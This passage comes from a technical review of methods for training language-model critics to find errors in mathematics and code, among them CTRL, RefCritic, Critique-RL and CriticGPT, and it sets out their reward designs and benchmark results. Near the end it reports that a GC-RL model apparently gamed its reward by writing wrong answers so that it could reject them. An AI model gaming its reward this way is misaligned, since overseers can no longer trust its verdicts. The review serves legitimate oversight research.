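Correction accuracy is an imperfect measure of criticism, since a model can ignore the given solution and solve the problem from scratch. The gains are also uneven across the eight benchmarks. On the mixed solutions, nearly two thirds of the average improvement comes from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where accuracy rose from 42.1% to 64.7%. Accuracy fell slightly on three of the other benchmarks.

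The F1 score is better evidence, because the critic has to point to the error. Unlike the usual version, it also requires a valid correction and lets the critic miss the labelled step by one, so these scores are not comparable with F1 scores from other papers. The score rose by at least 7 points on all four parts of ProcessBench, but only from 23.7 to 24.6 on PRM800K.

The reference solution seems to account for most of the gain. When Tang and colleagues trained the same model on critiques it had written without a reference, its F1 score levelled off at about 38.7, less than a point above the untrained model's. Critiques of errors the model had planted itself also did worse than SCRIT's. The check on corrections mattered less. In the small trials, leaving it out lowered F1 by 3.0 points and correction accuracy by 0.8 points.

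The method should also work in any other subject with known answers. A version trained on 10,000 critiques of science problems reached 67.4% correction accuracy on mixed science solutions, compared with 61.4% for the version trained on mathematics and 52.8% for the original model. The paper does not link to the critiques, the code or the trained models.

### Critiques written by a stronger model

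Other groups had a teacher model write critiques to train a smaller or less capable model. One of the earliest such projects was *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (Gao, Cai and colleagues), released in June 2024, slightly before OpenAI's similarly titled paper on CriticGPT. Gao and colleagues wanted to improve verifiers, the models that score many candidate solutions so that a program can choose the best. Developers usually train verifiers on right-or-wrong labels, which don't include the reason for an error. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write about 30,000 explanations of which steps were right or wrong and why.

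They first tested GPT-4 on 500 solutions whose labels they already had. It judged 85.1% of the steps correctly on GSM8K, but only 59.7% on MATH, a benchmark of harder competition problems. So they put the correct label for each step into the prompt, and GPT-4 only had to explain it. Graduate students then reviewed the results.

GPT-4's explanations helped the verifier more when GPT-4 had the labels while writing them. On GSM8K, a verifier that had seen no explanations judged 85.9% of final answers correctly. The figure was 86.2% for a verifier that had seen explanations written without labels, and 88.1% for one that had seen explanations written with labels.

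After MATH-Minos has learned from the explanations, a second stage of training makes it output only a score, so the finished verifier doesn't write critiques. The researchers also tried using its written verdicts directly, but these were less reliable, partly because the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes called a step wrong and the whole solution right. The results therefore show that critiques are useful training material, but not that a model of this size can write good ones. Gao and colleagues released their code and data.

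Xi and colleagues trained critics that do write. Their procedure, AutoMathCritique, has GPT-4o criticise solutions by Llama3-8B, and it mixes natural and planted errors. Some of the wrong solutions are ordinary failed attempts. For others, the researchers took a correct solution and made the model's choices more random from a certain step onwards until it went wrong, or told the model outright to insert a mistake. GPT-4o's hints varied accordingly:

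| Source of the wrong solution | What GPT-4o was told |
|---|---|
| Ordinary failed attempt | A reference solution |
| Added randomness from a chosen step | A reference solution and the likely starting point of the error |
| Mistake inserted on instruction | The exact place and details of the mistake |

GPT-4o got no hints about correct solutions, and the researchers discarded its critique if it objected to any step.

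To filter the critiques of wrong solutions, Xi and colleagues gave each one back to Llama3-8B and had the model revise its solution ten times. They kept the critique if more than 30% of the revisions reached the right answer. A single success wasn't enough, because the model sometimes ignores a bad critique and solves the problem anyway. This filter tests whether the explanation is useful, which a check on the verdict does not. But it can also pass a critique that simply gives away the answer, like the one in the worked example. Crowdworkers checked samples of the filtered data and judged 1.2% to be low quality.

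The resulting dataset has 76,321 critiques and is public on the project's MathCritique page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on it, then tested how often the models could tell whether a solution contained an error.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, trained | 79.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama3-70B, trained | 92.3% | 82.3% |
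| GPT-4o, the teacher | 91.5% | 85.4% |

DeepCritic, released in May 2025, uses a weaker teacher and relies more on labels. The student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the teacher is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that SCRIT trains. Yang and colleagues took solutions from PRM800K and had the teacher criticise one step at a time, without seeing the human labels. The teacher then wrote a second critique, which either tested the step in a different way or looked for flaws in the first critique. The researchers sampled 16 second critiques per step, chose one whose verdict matched the label, and discarded any solution in which a step had no match. The teacher then merged each pair of critiques into one text.

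In the solutions that remained, the teacher's first critique had approved 14% of the wrong steps and rejected 3% of the right ones. The merged texts keep these mistaken judgements and their corrections, so the pupil also trains on examples of a critic revising its judgement.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 4,500 such critiques. In the second, the student model wrote eight critiques of each solution. Each critique received a reward of 1 if it correctly identified the first error or correctly found none, and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues ran this stage once with 40,700 human-labelled solutions and once with 14,200 that they had labelled automatically. For the automatic labels, as in SPC's solver test, a model completed each solution many times from every step. A step was labelled the first error if no attempt continuing from it reached the right answer and more than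 half of the attempts from each earlier step did.

| Model | Average F1 on six test sets |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training | 34.1 |
| After imitating the teacher's critiques | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the teacher | 54.6 |
| After reinforcement learning, automatic labels | 63.5 |
| After reinforcement learning, human labels | 67.1 |

The final critic approves flawed solutions much less often than its teacher does. On the olympiad problems, it located 52.3% of the errors, almost twice the teacher's share. But it accepted only 72.9% of the correct solutions and wrongly rejected the rest. Yang and colleagues released the data and the models.

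### Does the teacher set a ceiling?

Tang and colleagues object to teacher-written critiques for three reasons. A model trained on them can critique no better than the person or model that supervised it. Stronger models and human annotators are expensive. Finally, whoever builds the most capable model has no stronger teacher. This last objection is the most serious because scalable oversight is meant for that situation.

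Some evidence suggests that a critic's quality depends on the model that taught it. In Xi and colleagues' tests, models taught by GPT-4o mostly performed worse than it did. Gao and colleagues found that explanations written by the open-weight Qwen2-72B worked about as well as GPT-4's. But when Mistral-7B, which is the same size as the verifier, wrote the explanations, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 85.4%, below the 86.2% of a verifier trained without explanations. Mistral-7B also had the correct labels in its prompt, so knowing the right verdict didn't make up for poor explanations. A weaker teacher does less damage in some settings. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on critiques by GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o lowered scores by about 4% but still beat ordinary fine-tuning, though those models were learning to solve problems, not to criticise.

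DeepCritic is the best counterexample. Its student model scored 54.1 after imitation training, almost exactly the same as its teacher, and training with label-based rewards then added 13 points. This is what one would expect if the teacher limits a student that only imitates, but not one that also learns from checked results. However, the teacher's score was not hard to beat. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the student's size with no special training as a critic, scored 63.4 on the same tests.

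Labels can filter out a teacher's wrong verdicts but, like SPC's rewards, they don't test the reasons given for a verdict. One of DeepCritic's showcase examples illustrates the problem. The task is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The solution calls the first integer x, writes the sum as 4x + 12 = y², and claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The paper marks this claim as the error. DeepCritic also rejects it as "too strong", arguing that y only has to be even.

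But the claim is true. Dividing the equation by 4 gives x + 3 = (y/2)². Since x is even, the left side is odd, so y/2 is odd too. That makes y twice an odd number, which is 2 more than one multiple of 4 and 2 less than the next. The critique leaves out the fact that x is even. The solution can be faulted for omitting this argument, but the critic rejected it for a false reason, and the reward for a matching verdict would have reinforced that reason.

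A teacher model's explanations can also be right where the labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues looked at 600 training solutions that were labelled "true" because they reached the correct answer, although their steps were faulty. GPT-4's explanations often contradicted that label. A verifier trained on the explanations caught 92% of these solutions, compared with 74% for one trained on labels alone.

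A model that is given the right answer before it writes a critique may work backwards and produce reasons that no one could have found without that answer, as in SCRIT's critiques that approved every step but the last. A small 2026 dataset, *mathcompose*, avoids this by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 criticise solutions blind and keeping only the critiques that name the same first error as PRM800K's labels, which about 77% do. DeepCritic's teacher also worked blind. This limits the data to errors the teacher can find by itself, and SCRIT used a reference to get past that limit.

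SCRIT also relies on outside help. Its answer key came from a specialised mathematics model and a reward model, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs reference solutions. They claim only that nobody has to supply the critiques. They report further gains from repeating the whole process for a second and third round, but after the first round SCRIT was still 14 points behind o1-mini at identifying errors. In practice, both approaches depend on trustworthy answers or labels, and neither yet offers a way to train critics for open-ended work.

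### Learning from real coding sessions

Programmers who use a coding agent seldom have an answer key, but what they do afterwards is some evidence of how good the work was. OpenHands, a company that makes an open-source coding agent, has used such evidence to train what it calls a critic. *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (OpenHands, 2026) introduces the model, and *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

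The researchers divided about 38,000 real conversations into 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent said it was finished. For 4% of the segments, they could measure code survival, the share of the agent's lines still present in the final version that the project accepted. To get a training signal from the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 model check every segment against a list of 24 features, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or frustrating the user. They gave o3 the user's reply if there was one, but no information about what later happened to the code. They then trained a model based on Qwen3-4B to predict both the features and code survival.

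Training on real sessions was essential for predicting code survival. Wang and colleagues measured how often a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. For code survival, the result was 0.45 for a critic trained only on benchmark tasks and 0.69 for the best one trained on real sessions. The critic's scores also helped in choosing between attempts. On 148 benchmark tasks where some of eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed, the critic picked a successful one 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

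But the OpenHands critic outputs a set of probabilities, not written critiques, and its model card describes it as a text classifier. Its output can indicate that the agent probably skipped some testing, but not which case the agent failed to test. In the terms used here, it is closer to a reward model. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) leaves problems such as missed edge cases to a separate code-review layer. The training data contained written criticism of natural errors, in messages where users told the agent what it had got wrong, but o3 reduced these messages to yes-or-no features.

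Other 2026 models for coding agents do give written feedback. The 30-billion-parameter reviewer in *SWE-Review* (2026) explores the repository, traces the cause of the problem and returns structured comments for the agent to act on. *Qwen3 4B Critic SFT* learned from critiques written by a teacher model.

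## The case for rewarding a critic by the repair it brings about

AutoMathCritique kept a critique for training only if it helped Llama3-8B correct its own solution. Other researchers use the same test as the training signal. The critic writes a critique, the generator reads it and tries again, and the critic gets a reward if the new answer is correct. This repair reward requires only a way to check answers, such as a test suite for a program or an answer key for a mathematics problem, so nobody has to judge the critique or write examples for the critic to imitate.

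Xie and colleagues applied the idea to code in February 2025 with CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning). The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, and they trained only the critic.

### CTRL's objective

Given a programming problem x, the generator writes a first program y′. The critic reads both and writes a critique c, which the generator uses to write a revised program y. A sandbox then runs y and returns R(y), which is 1 if the program passes all the tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the critic's parameters θ to maximise

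J(θ) = E[R(y)],

where E is the average over problems, first programs, critiques and revisions. J is therefore the share of revised programs that pass. It doesn't depend on whether the first program was right, so the critic earns as much for leaving a working program alone as for getting a broken one fixed.

Each critique contains an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The prompt forbids direct solutions. After training, the critic can work with the generator over several rounds, which end when the critic judges the program correct. Neither model receives test results during these rounds.

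### Learning from test results

Few of an untrained model's critiques lead to a working program, so reinforcement learning has few successes to reward. Xie and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on critiques that the model wrote with the help of hints. They took 18,820 competitive programming problems from the TACO collection, ran the generator's first program for each, and gave the critic a hint that depended on the result.

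| Result of the first program | Hint to the critic |
|---|---|
| Passes every test | The program is correct, so brief positive feedback is best |
| Fails every test | The program is entirely wrong, so the critique should recommend a fresh start |
| Passes some tests | A failing input, with the expected and actual outputs |
| Crashes | The code and the error message |

The critic had to use the hint without mentioning it, and the researchers discarded critiques that broke this rule. They then removed the hints and trained the model to write the same critiques from the problem and program alone, much as SCRIT does with reference solutions.

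The repair reward came in during the second stage. For each problem, the generator wrote four first programs, and the critic wrote eight critiques of each one. The generator revised the program once for every critique, and the sandbox tested the results. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compared the eight critiques of the same program. The advantage of critique i is

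A_i = (R(y_i) − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the eight rewards and σ is their standard deviation. As in SPC, training favours critiques that score above the average. If two of the eight revisions pass, for example, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The two successful critiques each have an advantage of 1.73, and the other six have −0.58. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the critic learns only from programs where the choice of critique seemed to matter.

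Xie and colleagues had first tried PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for CriticGPT. PPO normally relies on a value network, an additional model that predicts the final reward from the text written so far, to help work out which parts of a critique deserve credit. These predictions were unstable. The researchers think this is because a critique succeeds or fails as a whole, which makes it hard to credit any one part. The generator adds further noise, since it can fail after a good critique or succeed after a poor one. GRPO doesn't need a value network because it compares each reward with the group's average.

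### A model with two probabilities

A critic can raise accuracy by getting wrong answers fixed, but it can also lower accuracy by persuading the generator to change right ones. Xie and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let k be the probability that a right answer stays right after a revision, and f the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. If a share p of the answers is right before the revision, the share afterwards is

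p × k + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose that 10% of the answers are right at first, and that the critic keeps a fraction k = 90% of right answers and fixes a fraction f = 30% of wrong ones. After one revision, the share of right answers is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36%. With repeated revisions, the share approaches f / (1 − k + f) = 75%, where gains and losses balance. A weaker critic fixes fewer answers and levels off much sooner.

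| | Stronger critic | Weaker critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept (k) | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong answers fixed (f) | 30% | 15% |
| Right at the start | 10% | 10% |
| After one revision | 36% | 20.5% |
| After two | 51.6% | 26.3% |
| After three | 61.0% | 29.5% |
| Eventual limit | 75% | 33% |

If the generator ignored its first answer and the critique, k and f would be equal, and accuracy would stay at 10% no matter how many times it tried. Repeated attempts would then help only if someone could pick out the right answer.

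### Results on CodeContests

CodeContests is a benchmark of difficult competitive programming problems. The same generator wrote all the programs in this table.

| Feedback on the first program | Programs that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 7.88% |
| Critique from the untrained model | 8.36% |
| Raw test results | 8.97% |
| Critique from the untrained model, which sees the test results | 11.76% |
| CTRL after supervised fine-tuning | 8.36% |
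| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 11.76% |
| CTRL, two revisions | 14.18% |
| CTRL, three revisions | 15.15% |

Fine-tuning on the hinted critiques made the critic's verdicts more accurate but did not improve the revised programs, because the generator broke almost as many correct programs as it fixed incorrect ones. All of the improvement over self-critique came from training with the repair reward. After this training, the critic did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them.

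These figures imply that with CTRL's critic, about 89% of correct programs stayed correct in the first revision, close to the rate for the stronger critic in the model, but only about 5% of wrong programs were fixed. If those rates had held, 15.0% of programs would have passed after two revisions and 17.8% after three. The actual figures were lower, probably because the easier repairs came first and the remaining problems were harder.

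The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. One revision raised the pass rate from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.8% on MBPP+, a set of basic exercises. CTRL's critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it trained with.

### Using a judge instead of tests

CTRL needs a test suite, which rules out tasks such as summarising an article. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, June 2025) replaces the tests with a judge model. Its method, RCO, rewards a critique according to how often the judge prefers the revised answer to the original.

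Four Llama models served as generators and answered prompts in dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. The critic wrote four critiques of each answer, and the generator wrote five revisions for each critique. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared every revision with the original twice, swapping their order the second time because judges can favour an answer for its position. Each comparison scored 1 if the judge preferred the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it preferred the original. The critique's utility, U, is the average of its ten scores. For example, seven wins, two ties and one loss give a utility of 0.8.

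RCO collects all these scores before training. For each critique c, it then minimises

½ × (log(p_θ(c) / p(c)) − U(c)/β + log Z)²,

where p(c) is the critique's probability under the original critic and p_θ(c) its probability under the critic in training. Z is the average of exp(U/β) over the four critiques of the same answer, and β controls how far the critic may move from its starting point. The loss is zero when the critic has multiplied each critique's original probability by exp(U/β)/Z, which makes useful critiques more likely at the expense of the others.

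For comparison, Yu and colleagues also trained critics on the same judge's preferences between pairs of critiques. GPT-4 then judged the revisions on new prompts. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the critic, the average utility was 75.8% before training, 72.9% after training on preferences between critiques and 84.3% after RCO. So training on judgments of the revisions worked better than training on judgments of the critiques. But a judge's preference is a weaker check than a test suite, since the judge can prefer a revision because it reads better.

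### Adding a reward for the verdict

RCO and CTRL reward a critic only for how the revised answer turns out. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang et al., July 2025) combines this with a reward for correct verdicts, which had not been enough on their own. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 filtered critiques raised the verdict accuracy of a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 51.8% to 80.6% on solutions to AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition. Yet revision raised the share of the generator's answers that were right only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, or located an error without saying specifically how to fix it.

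RefCritic's reward is

V + λ × S,

where V is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer. S counts only if the original solution was wrong and the critic rejected it. With λ set to 1, a critic that rejects a wrong solution and gets three of the eight revisions right earns 1.375. It earns 1 for approving a correct solution and nothing for a wrong verdict. Because revisions are expensive to generate, the researchers trained with λ = 0 for 600 steps before setting it to 1 for another 300.

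The table shows how often the generator was right after one critique and revision.

| Training of the 14-billion-parameter critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-critique) | 14.5% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward, first period only | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward in both periods | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
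| Verdict reward, then verdict and repair | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, and it suggests that the repair reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points. Most of the improvement came from rewarding accurate verdicts, which help by themselves because the generator revises only the solutions that the critic rejects. With a reasoning model as critic and generator, adding the repair reward raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 but lowered it slightly on the other two benchmarks.

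Xi, Huang and colleagues showed in *Critique-RL* (October 2025) that rewarding a critic only for repair can go wrong. They trained critics based on Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, using three different reward formulas.

| First answer → revised answer | Reward for a correct revision | Reward for the change | Reward weighted towards corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
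| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Rewarding the critic for a correct revision, as CTRL does, made it too cautious, and so did rewarding it for the change in correctness. Both critics encouraged the generator to keep its answers, so it spoiled fewer right ones but didn't fix many more wrong ones. For any given first answer, these two rewards differ only by a constant, so an algorithm that compares critiques of the same answer would treat them alike. The reward weighted towards corrections made the critic push for more changes, which fixed more wrong answers but increased the risk of spoiling right ones. Under each of the three rewards, the critic became better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

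Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The reward in the second stage is

r_repair + β₁ × r_verdict − β₂ × KL,

where r_repair is 1 if the revised answer is right and r_verdict is the reward from the first stage. KL is the distance from the critic's state at the end of that stage, so the last two terms discourage it from losing its judgement while it learns to give better advice. Anyone repeating the work would have to choose β₁ afresh, since the paper gives it as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another.

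The researchers tested the parts separately on MATH, again with Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training of the critic | Right after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL's method | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Verdict stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Verdict stage, then repair reward alone | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Verdict stage, then the full second-stage reward | 48.6% | 82.8% |

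CTRL's method and the verdict stage gave almost the same accuracy after revision, although the verdict stage produced a much better judge. Combining the rewards worked best on both measures. Still, supervised fine-tuning had already produced 7.3 of the 11.7 points gained over the unaided generator. The generator had also trained on 12,000 examples of revised answers, so it was better prepared to use critiques than CTRL's unmodified generator.

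Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) added harder tests to the conference version of *Critique-RL*. A 7-billion-parameter critic raised the generator's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 6.7% to 8.5%, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 34.3% to 37.4%. But its verdicts on AIME 2025 were right only 30.1% of the time. A critic that rejected every answer would have been right more than 93% of the time, because that many of the generator's answers were wrong. The critic fine-tuned without reinforcement learning was right 6.67% of the time, the same as if it had approved every answer. Critique-RL reduced this tendency to approve wrong answers but was far from eliminating it.

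### Rewarding only the verdict

Dropping the repair reward reduces the compute needed for training, since the generator doesn't have to revise anything. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this for code in *Critique-Coder*, though they used criticism mainly as practice to make the model better at writing programs. In 80% of the training tasks, Qwen3-4B wrote a program, and its reward was the share of tests the program passed. In the other 20%, it criticised an existing program and received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label. The researchers labelled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, to allow for tests that timed out, so some programs labelled correct had real faults.

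On LiveCodeBench, the original model scored 54.2%. Training only on programming tasks raised this to 56.6%, and training on a mixture of programming and critique tasks raised it to 59.0%. Increasing the share of critique tasks lowered the average score across all the coding benchmarks, from 47.2 with 20% critique tasks to 46.2 with 50% and 44.5 with only critique tasks, which was slightly below the model's score before training.

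The resulting model was of little use as a critic of its own finished programs. Ruan and colleagues had it write ten programs for each problem and 64 critiques of each program. Choosing the program with the most favourable verdicts didn't improve the results. They suggest that a model can't reliably check a finished answer without the reasoning that led to it. RefCritic's results are evidence against this as a general rule, because training with the verdict reward alone made revisions more successful. However, RefCritic was a separate model trained only to criticise.

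Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, explain that a verdict is a noisy reward because a critic that guesses between "correct" and "wrong" will be right half the time, whereas a model seldom reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem by chance. Their method, GC-RL, trains one model to solve problems and to criticise its own solutions. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way solved 59.3% of problems on average, compared with 56.7% after training on solving alone. Its verdicts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 73.8% after training on criticism alone.

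These scores came from a reward of 0.7 for a correct verdict. Yang and colleagues then added a repair reward to reduce the noise. If the revised answer was right, the critic received another 0.7 for having rejected the original or 0.1 for having approved it. Both abilities improved further on a set of 500 MATH problems. However, this formula can reward a wrong rejection almost as much as a correct approval. When the original answer is right, the critic gets 0.8 for approving it if the generator keeps it, but 0.7 for rejecting it if the generator ignores the complaint or finds another route to the right answer. RefCritic avoids this by rewarding repairs only when the original was wrong.

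When GC-RL trained the model only on criticism of its latest answers, the model seemed to learn to game the reward by writing wrong answers and then rejecting them, which made a correct verdict easy. Training it to criticize answers written in advance prevented this, and so did also rewarding it for solving problems. CTRL and Critique-RL avoid the problem by keeping the generator fixed.

### What a successful repair measures

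A generator's success after reading a critique does not prove that the critique was good, although the argument for repair reward depends on that assumption. The generator might have succeeded on a second try anyway, or the critique might have given it the solution. AutoMathCritique's filter has the same problem.

Lucky revisions do limited harm during training. Every critique of the same program is equally likely to be followed by one, so GRPO cancels their effect on average by subtracting the group's mean reward, although plenty of noise remains. Luck matters more when researchers interpret the results. A critic whose explanations were useless could still raise accuracy by identifying which answers the generator should try again. If every CodeContests problem were equally hard, one new attempt at each failed problem would raise the pass rate from 7.88% to about 15.1%, more than CTRL's first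 revision achieved. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true gain would be smaller.

CTRL's results suggest that the critic's verdicts account for little of the gain. A generator given the raw test results, which show which programs failed, still reached a pass rate of only 8.97%. The critic's verdicts were also about as accurate before reinforcement learning as after it (average F1 scores of 68.6 and 69.1), but the pass rate rose from 8.36% to 11.76%, so something else in the critiques must have improved. Xie and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a generator that tries again with no feedback.

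Yu and colleagues ran that comparison for RCO. The accuracies below are for the same set of generators, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the critic. MBPP is the collection that MBPP+ extends.

| | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 17.1% | 42.1% | 35.8% |
| Revision without a critique | 22.9% | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Revision after an untrained critic | 25.4% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Revision after an RCO critic | 32.3% | 71.0% | 41.1% |

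Revision without a critique accounts for 26% of the total gain on MBPP, 38% on MATH and 43% on GSM8K. The critic accounts for the rest, but it was a newer model than some of the generators and may have been able to solve problems that they couldn't. With the older Llama-2-7B-Chat as the RCO critic, accuracy on MATH was 24.2%, only 1.3 points above revision without a critique. On GSM8K, this older critic still added almost 10 points.

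*Critique-RL* contains the cleanest test of whether the text of a critique matters. Xi and colleagues used an answer key to decide which solutions needed revision, so no critic could gain an advantage from better verdicts. Every critic received the same wrong answers, and the generator had the same number of attempts. On MATH with the 3-billion-parameter models, accuracy was 48.4% with the fine-tuned critic, 50.2% with CTRL's method and 53.3% with Critique-RL. They also compared rounds of answering, criticising and revising with taking the most common of three times as many independent answers. The rounds with a critic did better, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain either.

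It is harder to rule out that the critic supplies the solution. CTRL's prompt forbids the critic from giving the solution, and RefCritic's tells it not to reveal any answer. Before fine-tuning its model, RefCritic also filtered out critiques that risked giving the solution away. But neither reward formula penalises breaking these rules, so reinforcement learning can favour critiques that come as close to a solution as the prompt allows.

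One of CTRL's sample critiques concerns a program meant to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counted the substrings that met each condition and added the two totals, so it counted a substring twice if it met both. For the string "10" with k = 1, it returned 6 instead of 3. The critic pointed out the overlap but also claimed, wrongly, that the program missed some substrings. It recommended nested loops to check every substring and didn't mention the simpler repair of subtracting those counted twice. A generator that followed this advice would write a correct program, though a slow one for long strings, so the critique would earn the full reward despite its false claim.

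Other measurements suggest that CTRL often leads the generator to replace a program instead of correcting it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the original and revised programs was 0.31 with CTRL's critic and 0.48 with self-critique. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that CTRL recommends structural changes where they are needed. The low similarity could also occur if the critic describes a different solution or tells the generator to start again, as the hints recommended for programs that failed every test. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL timed out, compared with 10.5% of the original programs.

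There is some evidence that critics do more than solve the problem and pass on the answer. If that were their main contribution, training the generator to solve problems should work about as well as training a critic. In Xi and colleagues' test on MATH with Qwen2.5-7B, the directly trained generator reached 49.8%, while a generator without reinforcement learning reached 58.4% when paired with a Critique-RL critic. They also gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and had it check 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. GPT-4o rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality and found the verdict correct in 96.2%. In the other 3.8%, about 23 critiques, the generator fixed its answer even though the critic had misjudged it. Because all 600 critiques came from successful repairs, the check can't show how often a good critique went unrewarded. A high rating also doesn't rule out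 that the critique contained the answer.

A more direct test would remove any part of the solution from the critiques and measure how much of the gain remained. None of these papers appears to report such a test. The alternative is to check whether the critic can find the error, regardless of what the generator does next. On ProcessBench, RefCritic's training raised the average F1 score for locating the first error from 49.7 to 68.0 with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and from 68.8 to 77.1 with the reasoning model, although neither critic had trained on labels for individual steps. Both had trained on verdicts as well as repairs, so the gains can't be attributed to the repair reward alone. Finding the right step is also only part of a useful explanation, and when Yu and colleagues asked people to compare critiques, the critiques people preferred didn't reliably lead to better revisions.

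## Do critics trained on planted errors catch real ones?

Critics trained on planted errors can catch real ones, but this seems to depend on how the planted errors are made. In the few direct tests, training on planted errors helped critics find real ones, except where researchers simply asked a language model to make mistakes. Much of the remaining evidence comes from program repair and self-correction, and only partly applies to critics.

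### OpenAI's inserted and natural bugs

OpenAI's inserted bugs were more severe than its natural ones and harder for contractors to catch, though the natural set includes only errors a rater had already noticed. McAleese and colleagues relied on inserted bugs for most of the project and later checked whether this had skewed their critics. For each model, they compared how often its critiques identified the inserted bug with how often its critiques of naturally faulty code were comprehensive. CriticGPT without the search over candidate critiques did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. This version had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The paper doesn't list or count these types.

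On natural bugs, this version could be even less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues say this is because it made fewer claims, more of which were true, and had received less training than the production model. To remove the difference in training, they trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of ordinary ChatGPT data, at a scale closer to the critic's. The critic caught more natural bugs than this model, and a larger share of its claims were true. Training on inserted bugs therefore seems to have helped the critic find natural ones, even though it narrowed what the critic looked for. The training data also included thousands of unaltered answers, but critics trained on those alone had done much worse on natural bugs.

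The search, which produces longer critiques and keeps those the reward model scores highly, generally improved results on both collections. When CriticGPT used the search, raters preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons on natural bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also looked for natural errors that raters had missed. They ran the version without search on a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without critiques marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have swayed them. Still,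 a critic trained largely on planted Python bugs found many natural errors of other kinds.

### SCRIT's three-way comparison

Tang and colleagues compared planted and natural errors more directly while developing SCRIT. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on critiques produced in three ways from the same problems and solutions. In the first, SCRIT's own method, the model criticised natural errors with a reference solution provided. In the second, it criticised the same errors without the reference. In the third, it planted an error in a correct solution and then criticised the altered solution, again without a reference.

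| Training critiques | Correction accuracy | Error identification, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| Planted errors | 49.0% | Unstable |
| Natural errors, no reference | 55.1% | 38.7 |
| Natural errors, with a reference | 58.3% | 45.1 |

Correction accuracy is averaged over three sets of solutions: wrong ones, a mixture of right and wrong ones, and the model's own. Training on planted errors left the critic 4 points less accurate than no training at all, and its accuracy fell as the researchers added more examples. The model had no reference for the planted errors, so the fair comparison is with criticism of natural errors without a reference, which scored 6.1 points higher. SCRIT scored 9.3 points higher, but it also had the benefit of a reference.

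Tang and colleagues read the planted errors and found them simple and repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic mistakes and confused variables. In one published example, the model violated a basic property of absolute values, and in another it used the wrong price range. Training on many such errors may teach a critic to look for mistakes that capable models rarely make.

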